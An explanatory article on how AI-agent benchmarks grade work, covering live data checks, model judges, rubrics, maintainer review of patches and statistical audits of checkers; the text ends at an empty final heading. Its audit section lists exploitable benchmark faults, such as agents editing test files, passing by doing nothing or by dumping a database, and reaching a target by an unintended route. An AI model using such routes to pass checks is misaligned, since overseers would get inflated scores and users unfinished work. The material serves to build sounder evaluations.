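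*TimeSage-EV*, a 2026 benchmark by Yao, Kong and colleagues, saves both the references and the material that agents need. It covers 60 recurring tasks based on public data, such as monitoring El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. When an institution publishes new figures and a report, the agent receives the figures and all the earlier reports, but not the new one. The agent answers the same questions as in the previous period and writes its own report.

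A script updates the benchmark every month. It downloads the new data, hides the newest report from the agent and works out the reference answers by fixed rules. For some answers, a program applies a rule to the figures, such as a threshold that separates two climate states. Others come from the text of the hidden report, where a language model helps find the relevant passage.

The researchers also keep a frozen version with 1,485 sets of questions and answers from February 2023 to May 2026. A new agent can attempt the task for any past period using the data and reports from that time, so its score is comparable with the published scores. The live version tests the agent on figures that nobody had when the frozen version appeared. A builder with the resources should maintain both versions, because newer models may have seen the frozen answers in training.

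### Comparing the reply with the new answer

After a program produces the reference answer, the grader must still compare it with the agent's reply, and several of these benchmarks use a language model for that comparison.

| Benchmark | How it compares the reply with the current answer |
|---|---|
| LiveSearch | A Gemini model applies the question's matching rule |
| FinSearchComp | A model judge applies written criteria, including a margin of error |
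| MCP-Universe | Code checks the format and the content |
| LiveMCP-101 | GPT-4.1 gives a mark from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success |
| TimeSage-EV | Code checks labels, yes/no answers and numbers, and a DeepSeek model marks the reports |

Hu and colleagues tested their judge by having people check its verdicts on five models' responses. The judge was less accurate on current data than on historical data.

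| Type of question | Accuracy, global markets (%) | Accuracy, Greater China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current data | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Simple historical lookup | 96.8 | 95.5 |
| Complex historical investigation | 97.4 | 99.8 |

At 91.5% accuracy, about one verdict in 12 was wrong. A changing price may be harder to mark because the judge has to decide whether a small difference is within the permitted margin. The complex historical questions may also have been unusually easy to mark, since no model answered much more than half of them correctly and a judge can easily reject an answer that is far from the reference. The figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

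Luo and colleagues rejected model judges for MCP-Universe, partly because a judge's knowledge ends with its training and so can't cover today's prices. This objection doesn't apply to the judges in LiveSearch and FinSearchComp, which don't have to rely on memory because they receive the current reference answer and only compare it with the reply. Luo and colleagues' other objection, that judges can be biased by style, still applies.

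Code can grade an answer only if the agent puts it where the code can find it. In MCP-Universe, GPT-4.1 passed 96% of the format checks, but OpenAI's o3 passed only 74% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only 51%. These models are from 2025, and a separate formatting step might have fixed the format of many of their answers. Where nearly all the answers are numbers, as in LiveSearch, a builder could use such a step and then apply the tolerance in code, instead of having a model decide whether two numbers are close enough.

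#### References written as code

*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, by Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues at Adobe (2026), proposes storing each reference as a Python function that recalculates the answer from live data. A model judge breaks the function's output and the agent's response into single claims, then matches them. The engineers tested whether the judge agreed better with experts when it had this kind of reference than when it had a written description of how to find the answer, or no reference. Three experts marked the same responses.

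The researchers measured agreement on passes and failures with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. The judge scored 0.427 with the functions, 0.331 with the written descriptions and −0.379 with no reference.

The difference between the first two is smaller than it looks. The paper's precision and recall figures for the 53 cases imply that the judge agreed with the experts on 34 cases with the functions and 33 with the written descriptions. With no reference, it agreed on only 17. This is good evidence that the judge needed a reference, but very weak evidence that code was better than prose. The functions did use 16% fewer tokens per case.

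The study also provides little evidence about changing values. The cases tested whether an agent could identify the goal of a prediction task and find the right datasets in an artificial company database. In one, a risk committee wants to predict which credit card customers will fail to pay. The reference lists the datasets to use, the event to predict and the customer details to include, none of which changes from day to day. In the worked example, the function retrieves a stored description. Tamhane and colleagues say the same design would work for functions that calculate an answer from live data, but their experiment didn't test this.

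They also acknowledge that the judge will mark down a good response if the function is incomplete. If a request has three parts and the function covers only two, the judge will count correct statements about the third as errors.

### When no program can find the answer

Some questions have many right answers, which change over time. If a user asks for a day-hiking bag under $75, dozens of products may qualify, and the list will change with prices and stock. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such requests by checking the agent's answer instead of calculating one in advance.

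EverydayBench has 77 tasks, including shopping, travel planning and research. In one, the agent recommends one to three studio flats to rent and cites the page for each listing. Code recalculates the monthly cost and checks it against the user's limit. GPT-5.4 then opens the cited pages during grading, checks whether they support the stated rents and availability dates, and uses these findings to grade each part of the work against a written rubric. The best of 23 combinations of agent and model met the benchmark's standard on 54.55% of the tasks.

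Because the checker reads live pages, the same response can get different scores on different days. Huang and colleagues measured this by scoring one fixed set of agents' responses three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain the fall, because repeated scoring of another fixed set changed the average by less than one point.

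Huang and colleagues regard this as a useful feature, since a recommendation based on an old price is worth less to the user. But it makes late marking unfair. If a builder marked one agent's work immediately and another's after 20 days, the second could score six points lower even if the work was equally good. The researchers therefore mark each agent's work soon after it finishes. When they ran three agents again 30 days later and marked the new work promptly, scores did not generally decline and the agents ranked in the same order.

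Part of the fall may come from pages the checker can't open rather than from outdated recommendations. A shop may move a page or block the checker while the price stays the same. EverydayBench records a claim as unverified, not false, if it can't open the page, but the rubric judge receives that finding and may still lower the mark. Saving a copy of each cited page when the agent finishes would separate the two causes, because the checker could then test whether a claim was right at the time as well as whether it still is.

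The model that reads the pages also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues changed a value, such as a price, in each of 120 claims, and the model caught 103 of the changes, missing about one in seven. It also flagged 14 of 120 unchanged claims, or about one sound claim in nine.

Even a perfect reader would show only that the cited page supports the claim. If an agent cites a shop's old page that lists a bag at $70, but the shop now charges $85, the checker will find $70 on the page and accept it. To catch this, the builder would need a second source for the price or a rule about which pages count as evidence. The studio task has such a rule and accepts rents and availability dates only from a listing page that the property controls.

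## Grading open-ended work, and what program checks miss

A piece of work can use current, well-sourced figures and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. Suppose a company that makes commercial ovens asks an agent, "Should we start selling to hotels in Portugal? Write a market report of up to ten pages, with a spreadsheet of the figures." Many different reports would serve the company well, so a benchmark builder has no single reference answer to compare them with. The request is an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable results of varying quality.

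### What a program can see in a market report

A program can still confirm that both files exist and open, that the report has no more than ten pages, and that every link works. If the text puts the market at €40 million three years ago and €46 million now, the program can find both figures in the spreadsheet and confirm that the growth is 15%. With more effort, it can open each cited page and look for the figure there.

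The company could still be badly misled by a report that passes all these checks.

| What the program confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The figures match the spreadsheet | Both include ovens for homes, which the company doesn't make |
| The growth rate is correct | One hotel chain refitted all its kitchens, and nobody expects another to do so |
| The links work | They lead to advertising by a rival manufacturer |
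| There is a section on competitors | It leaves out the supplier that most hotels use |

The builder could catch the missing supplier by listing it in advance and having the program search for its name. This requires someone who knows the market, and it catches only the omissions that person anticipated. The recommendation is harder to check, because two experienced analysts could read the same figures and disagree about whether to enter the market. Whether the advice is useful also depends on the reader. A company with a distributor in Spain needs different advice from one that has never exported anything.

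How much this matters depends on how often reports that pass the checks are actually good. The best evidence comes from software, where work often has both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide what goes into a project.

### Code that passes its tests and isn't accepted

In a small comparison in August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' own programmers in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes in full and found that none could go into the project without further work.

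Only four of those 15 changes passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had faults such as bad formatting, and two had other quality problems. One did not do the job properly, even though it passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that passed. Four changes by one model are very little evidence, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

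METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

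The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores even after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that a little under 60% of the models' attempts passed the tests and a little under a quarter would have been merged, or about a third after the adjustment.

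Dividing by 0.68 treats the rejection of human work as noise. Some of it probably was, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. But the maintainers lacked their usual automatic review tools, and a project's standards may have risen since it accepted the original change. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere between the two figures.

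The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the fault, it broke something else, or the code was poor. All three reasons occurred among changes that had passed the tests, so the tests missed some functional failures as well as poor code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its attempts failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models, which a ranking by test scores would not have shown.

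The study also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the standard error is 5.5 points, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when only models that were the best of their time are compared, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Some rejected changes might have needed only a comment and a second try, and the researchers don't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

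The tests were more reliable when they rejected a change than when they passed one. The 31 failed changes were for 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more faulty tests, but it covered only problems that a strong model often failed.

### Turning a maintainer's opinion into a rule

Hiring maintainers to read every change is too slow for a benchmark used to grade each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a way to collect maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

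Every task has a rubric, a written list of criteria that are judged separately. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that fails one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Programs check many of the criteria. They run the usual tests and style checks, and they can limit which files the agent may change and by how many lines. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault.

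Language models grade the rest. One judges style, and another adapts the benchmark's tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct change doesn't fail because it uses a different function name. This addresses the most common fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, though the model can also make mistakes when it rewrites the tests.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. The change fails a blocker because a programmer might later redirect the function's output, which would separate the first line from the rest.

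That is a reasonable worry, but another maintainer might have accepted the change and fixed the problem later. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. FrontierCode applies one maintainer's opinion consistently, which makes its scores repeatable, but other maintainers could reasonably disagree with that opinion.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, the prompt may report a fault in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same fault, and the agent is expected to find and fix both. The stricter standard separated the models much more clearly.

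| Model | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

A change with no blocking fault can still lose marks for style, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share without a blocking fault must be at least as high as the score, so it is at least 45.5% for Opus 5.5.

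The benchmark may also be stricter than the projects. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the accepted version. A low score on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore doesn't mean that a model's code is equally far below the standard of the code programmers merge every day.

### Splitting an answer into claims

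The oven company's report has no tests to run, but a benchmark builder can still break the question of whether the report is good into several smaller ones. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,000 tasks in which an agent has to gather facts from several online services.

1. An expert completes the task and lists the facts that any correct answer should contain. The lists average 4.7 claims.
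2. A model judge reads the agent's final answer and gives each claim 1 if the answer fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The average of these marks is the answer's coverage.
4. The answer passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

The agent can use any tools in any order, because the judge compares only the answer with the list. A longer answer scores higher only if the added text covers another claim.

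However, an answer can pass without the claim the user most needed. If a task has four claims and the answer fully covers three, its coverage is 0.75, which is enough to pass. The average also covers only the listed claims, so a false statement that contradicts none of them doesn't lower the score. This matters more when the user wants advice than when they want a few facts, because one false statement can ruin otherwise accurate advice.

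### Scoring one answer with a weighted rubric

A weighted rubric can give more points to important criteria and deduct points for harmful statements. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies one to each of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as advising the user to call an ambulance, and gave each criterion a positive or negative number of points. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

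The same method works for the oven company. Suppose an agent's summary reads: "The Portuguese market for hotel ovens is worth €46 million and will grow by 5% a year. We recommend entering it in 2027 through a local distributor." An expert might have written this rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct size of the market | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains how the main competitor sells | 5 | No | 0 |
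| Makes a clear recommendation | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Names the biggest risk | 3 | No | 0 |
| Presents a forecast as certain | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The summary earns 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 4 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 15, so its score is 20%.

A single mistake by the judge can change the score a great deal. If the judge overlooks the words "will grow" and doesn't apply the penalty, the score rises to 7/15, or 47%. The builder's scoring rules matter just as much. Under MCP-Atlas's rule, with the four positive criteria as claims, the summary has a coverage of 0.5 and fails. If the builder makes the competitor criterion a blocker, as in FrontierCode, the score is zero. The same decisions on every criterion can therefore produce three different results, so scores from different rubrics aren't comparable.

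The rubric also gives the summary points for making a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is sound. Adding two sentences, one on the competitor and one on the main risk, would raise the agent's score to 11/15 (73%), even if entering the market would lose the company money. The builder could add a criterion for sound advice, but then the judge would have to decide what counts as sound.

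### Asking experts which is better

Experts can often tell which of two reports is better without being able to list every reason in advance. GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, relies on this ability. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the result may be a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An experienced professional supplies each task, based on real work, and their own finished result. A model attempts the same task. Other professionals in that occupation then compare the two results without being told which is the model's, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

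For the oven company, a reader would compare the agent's report with an analyst's. A reader who knows the industry might notice that the agent had counted the wrong ovens, even if no rubric covered that mistake. But the result is only relative, so an agent can win with a poor report if the analyst's is worse, and its win rate changes if the builder hires a better analyst. Even with the authors' names hidden, a reader who recognises a model's usual style may no longer be judging blind.

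Experts also disagree. OpenAI reported that GDPval's experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, while an automatic judge agreed with them on 66%. The gap is small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other.

### How far model judges agree with experts

Model judges do better when an expert has already decided what a good answer contains. When Bandi and colleagues had three models from different companies mark every MCP-Atlas task, the choice of judge changed each tested model's score by only 2.1 to 4.6 points. But the top three models were only 4 points apart, so their order could still depend on the judge. Judges that agree may also be making the same mistakes.

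Judges are much less reliable when they have nothing to compare the work with, as Tamhane and colleagues found with data science tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an even harder decision, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so there were no results to check against, and the benchmark scores a model by how often it agrees with an experienced researcher.

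Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Both steps were needed, as agreement after discussion was only 49% across all confidence levels. The discussions exposed real disagreements about which techniques would work, but also simple errors, such as misreading a proposal.

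The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures describe the clearest cases, so researchers would agree less often on an ordinary pair.

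The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so it did only narrowly better than chance. No other model was clearly better than chance, although several were among the best at coding and other agentic tasks. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

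Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. When the order of two proposals was swapped, a model's stated probability that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues average the probabilities from both orders so that this bias favours neither proposal, but the models most affected still tended to do worse.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A score so far below chance suggests it was consistently applying the wrong standard. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on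 those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

A builder might find and correct this kind of error by comparing a judge's reasons with those of experts. Showing the judge examples of experts' preferences was less dependable. It helped some models but not others, and some seemed to learn shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Do checkable tasks make AI look better than it is?

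Scores on tasks that a program can check may overstate what AI can do in general, for two reasons. First, developers can use a checker to reward a model automatically millions of times during training, so models get far more practice at checkable work than at work that needs an expert's opinion. Second, benchmark builders choose tasks that a program can mark, so even a benchmark with perfect checkers is an unrepresentative sample of what people want done.

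Suppose a fraction c of a job consists of checkable tasks. A model succeeds at a fraction A of those and a fraction B of the others, so its success rate over the whole job is

cA + (1 − c)B.

A benchmark of checkable tasks reports only A. It overstates the model's ability at the job by

A − [cA + (1 − c)B] = (1 − c)(A − B).

If a program can check 40% of the tasks in a job, and the model succeeds at 80% of those and 50% of the rest, the benchmark score is 80% but the true success rate is 62%, an overstatement of 18 points. The overstatement disappears if the model is equally good at both kinds of task, so the argument depends on whether the model really does worse on the tasks a program can't check.

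There is some evidence that it is. METR's maintainers accepted far fewer changes than the tests passed, although this compares two standards for the same tasks, not two kinds of task. More directly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

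The stronger claim that recent progress is largely confined to checkable work is harder to defend. METR reported in November 2026 that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers assigned these tasks because they wanted them done, not because a program could mark them.

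OpenAI's figures also show that tasks that are harder to check aren't always harder for AI. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which often calls for judgement about whether something looks wrong. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, although people can usually test such code by running it.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also reports rapid progress on open-ended research. In each of its eight tasks, a model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Sherburn measures how much computing the model's experiments need to match the best human expert's score. If the expert's experiments take 20 hours on a particular chip and the model's take 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to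 4.37).

Even on the same tasks, the apparent pace of progress depends on what the benchmark's builder chooses to measure. According to Sherburn, the multiplier of the leading models on eight tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But when Sherburn measured the final scores that models reached on those tasks, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

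The best model beats experts at research judgement in TasteVal but falls well behind them in TASTE. The two test different things. In TasteVal, experiments lead to a scored result, so a model can learn from each attempt and a program can determine who did better. In TASTE, the model has to predict what an experienced researcher would prefer, with no experiment to run. Strong results in TasteVal are therefore compatible with the argument from training, because its goal is checkable even though many of its steps are open-ended.

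How questions are selected can also make AI look worse than it is. Benchmark builders often remove questions that current models already answer, as BrowseComp did, and some mathematics benchmarks are too hard for nearly everyone. A model that fails most of those problems may still be able to do much of an ordinary job.

The evidence therefore supports the weaker version of the argument better than the stronger one. An 80% score on checkable tasks is a poor estimate of the share of a job that a model can do. A large rise in that score is better evidence that models can do more of the job, because they have also been improving at other work, but it doesn't show how much more.

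### Whether to accept noisier judgement

The best reason to keep program checks is that a failed check usually points to a real fault. A market report with broken links and incorrect totals needs more work, whatever an expert thinks of its argument. Running these checks first also saves the expert from reading reports that would fail anyway. FrontierCode's blockers work in much the same way.

Program checks also apply the same standard over time. If a panel of experts accepts 50% of one model's reports this year and 60% of another's next year, the second model may be better, or the panel may have become more lenient. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* raises this possibility for software, where maintainers may change their standards as models write and review more of the code. A builder can rule out a change in standards by rerunning an old set of program checks on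 both models.

The case for noisier judgement is that a builder can reduce noise by collecting more of it, while no number of extra items will make a link checker notice bad advice. The earlier formula for a measured score shows what this costs. If a judge has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate p, and both are the same for two models, the measured difference between the models is

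(1 − r − p) × the true difference.

A judge that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction shrinks a true difference of 10 points to 6. To detect that difference as reliably as with a perfect judge, the builder needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many items. A judge that is wrong 40% of the time in each direction shrinks the difference to 2 points, and the builder needs about 25 times as many items, so a test that would have required 200 market reports requires 5,000. A judge with a 20% error rate may well be worth using, but one with a 40% error rate rarely would be.

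This calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates with both models. Suppose each model writes a good report half the time, and the judge wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones. It wrongly accepts 20% of the first model's bad reports but 40% of the second's, because it favors longer reports and the second model writes longer ones. The first model scores 50% and the second 60%, although they are equally good. Adding more items would not correct this error, and it would make the builder more confident in the wrong result.

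The builder of the oven test can limit both problems by having experts list what a report should contain before any judge reads one. An expert might spend a day listing the right market figures, the main competitors and the known risks. A model judge can then check each report against the list, and the builder can reuse it for every model tested until the market changes. If the expert spent that day reading reports instead, they could catch errors that the list would miss, but their opinions would apply only to the reports they read.

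## Testing the checker before trusting the score

A benchmark builder can find many of a checker's mistakes before anyone relies on its scores, and can estimate how often the remaining ones occur. The audit has six steps:

1. Give the checker right answers in varied forms, near misses and empty responses, and run an agent that does nothing.
2. Have people label a random sample of passes and failures.
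3. Estimate the checker's error rates from the labels and correct the score.
4. Re-solve the questions where strong models agree with each other but not with the reference answer.
5. Rerun the checker on stored responses after every change.
6. Publish the checker's version and error rates.

### Valid tasks and valid outcome checks

Zhu and colleagues, who tested τ-bench with empty responses, drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its 43 items cover the tasks, the checker and the published results.

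Under the checklist, a task is valid if agents with the tested ability can complete it and other agents cannot. An outcome check is valid if it passes every attempt that completes the task and no others.

τ-bench's impossible airline requests have a valid outcome check but are not valid tasks, because an agent can pass them without knowing the fare rules. WebArena's question about a journey on foot and by car has the opposite fault, because the task is reasonable but the checker accepted a wrong total. A better comparison would fix the journey question but not the airline requests.

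Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid outcome checks, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table includes some of these faults and one from CVE-Bench, a security benchmark the researchers repaired separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline items and 6% of shop items |
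| τ-bench | Some items accept any reply containing the right text | An agent that prints the whole database passes another 2% of airline items and 3.6% of shop items |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can change the test files | An agent could score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | The share of correct programs is about 31 points too high |
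| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The checker looks for a command in a log, even if the command never ran | Scores are up to 32.5 points too high |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain from the fault, but they don't measure how much it inflated the published scores. An ordinary agent may pass some impossible requests by reading the rules and refusing correctly.

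One item on the checklist requires a benchmark's setup to stay the same over time, which rules out, for example, using a live website. Benchmarks with questions about current prices or weather can't meet this requirement, so their builders should repeat the audit whenever a data source changes.

### Starting with answers whose verdict is known

The easiest tests use responses the builder already knows are right or wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for the current temperature in degrees Celsius at a named weather station in Paris. The recomputed reference is 18.4, and the checker accepts answers within 0.5 of it.

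| Response | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | Pass | The plain answer |
| It's 18.4 °C. | Pass | Extraction and units |
| 18.8 | Pass | A value just inside the tolerance |
| 19.0 | Fail | A value just outside it |
| −18.4 | Fail | The sign |
| 65.1 °F | Fail | The required unit |
| 16.9 | Fail | Yesterday's reading at the same hour |
| 18.4 or 16.9 | Fail | Two competing answers |
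| An empty response | Fail | Missing answers |

The builder should write such a set for each type of answer and add a case whenever someone finds a new mistake. For a time-varying question, the set should include old reference answers, as in the LiveSearch audit.

For an agent's task, a script that completes the task serves as the known right answer. The printable version of UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* calls this an oracle solver. If the script fails, either the task is impossible or the checker is wrong.

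Scripted attempts can also reveal when a task is too easy to pass. When Zhu and colleagues tried one type of attack in CVE-Bench, every attempt passed. They found that agents could reach the target server by an unintended route, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

The builder should also run a do-nothing agent on every item and publish its score beside the models' scores. If this agent passes 38% of the items, a model's score of 40% is little evidence of ability. The items it passes also test whether an agent refuses when it should, so it is better to keep them and require a reason for refusing, as WebArena Verified does.

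### Having people label passes and failures

Testing a checker on known answers can show that it makes a certain mistake, but not how often real responses trigger it. To measure that, people need to label a random sample of the responses the checker has marked.

The labellers shouldn't see the checker's verdicts or working, which could mislead them. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests a program for recalculating numbers in AI-written papers. In an early audit, the auditors could read the recipe for recalculating each number. In a second audit, auditors who couldn't see the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors under review. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a different quantity. These auditors were language models, but people could be misled in the same way.

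Labellers should also decide whether a response is right before they see the reference answer, since the reference may be wrong. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict a fictional character's decisions, three outside experts answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 of them. A fourth expert then reviewed the other 19 and upheld every key, but this is weaker evidence because that expert knew which answers were keyed.

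Some agents have passed without doing the task, and reading transcripts of their runs helps find these cases. Transcripts can also reveal problems with a prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers they had already found.

Suppose a checker passes 700 of 1,000 responses. People label 140 of the passes and find one wrong answer, which implies about five among all 700. They also label 100 of the failures and find 26 right answers, which implies 78 among all 300. By these estimates, the checker passed about 695 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and failed about 78 right answers and 222 wrong ones.

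| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 695 | 78 | 773 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 222 | 227 |

The true score is therefore about 77%, not 70%. The false rejection rate is 78/773, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 5/227, or 2%.

Small samples can miss rare mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found no false acceptances in a sample of 25 out of 748 cases. That result is still consistent with a false acceptance rate of up to about 13%.

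### Correcting the score

Once a builder knows a checker's error rates, they may be able to correct the scores of other models without labelling more responses. The correction reverses the earlier formula for a measured score. If p is now the true score, s the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass, the observed score is

q = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f).

Solving for the true score gives

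p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If q is 0.70, s is 0.90 and f is 0.02, the true score is (0.70 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.77. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, but it works for any checker that gives pass-or-fail verdicts.

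#### When the ranking is wrong

A checker's error rates can differ between models. For example, a checker that accepts no wrong answers may still reject many of one model's correct answers because it doesn't recognise the form they are written in.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Observed score | 0.776 | 0.748 |

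Model B is better but ranks lower. Dividing each model's observed score by its own acceptance rate restores the correct order. Using the average rate of 0.925 for both gives 0.839 and 0.809, so model B still ranks lower. Applying the same error rates to every model cannot change their order if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which two judges marked answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference between s and f was 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The builder should therefore label some responses from each model before comparing the models.

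#### What sampling error does

The labelled sample gives only estimates of s and f, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose people label m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the checker marks n other responses. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f).

With 500 marked responses, the observed score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If the estimates of s and f come from 100 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the corrected score of 77% has a margin of about 7 points. Marking more responses without adding labelled answers would not reduce this margin below about 5 points.

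Dividing by s − f makes the correction unreliable for a poor checker. If s is 0.60 and f is 0.40, the correction multiplies any error in the observed score by five. The approximation also fails if the sample contains no false acceptances, because it then treats f as exactly zero. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels before calculating the interval.

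More labels can't make up for auditing a different kind of response from the ones being scored. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used error rates from a 288-row audit to correct a comparison on 300 other cases. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger audit would narrow this range, but the result would still depend on the checker having the same error rates on both sets.

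### Re-solving questions with suspect answers

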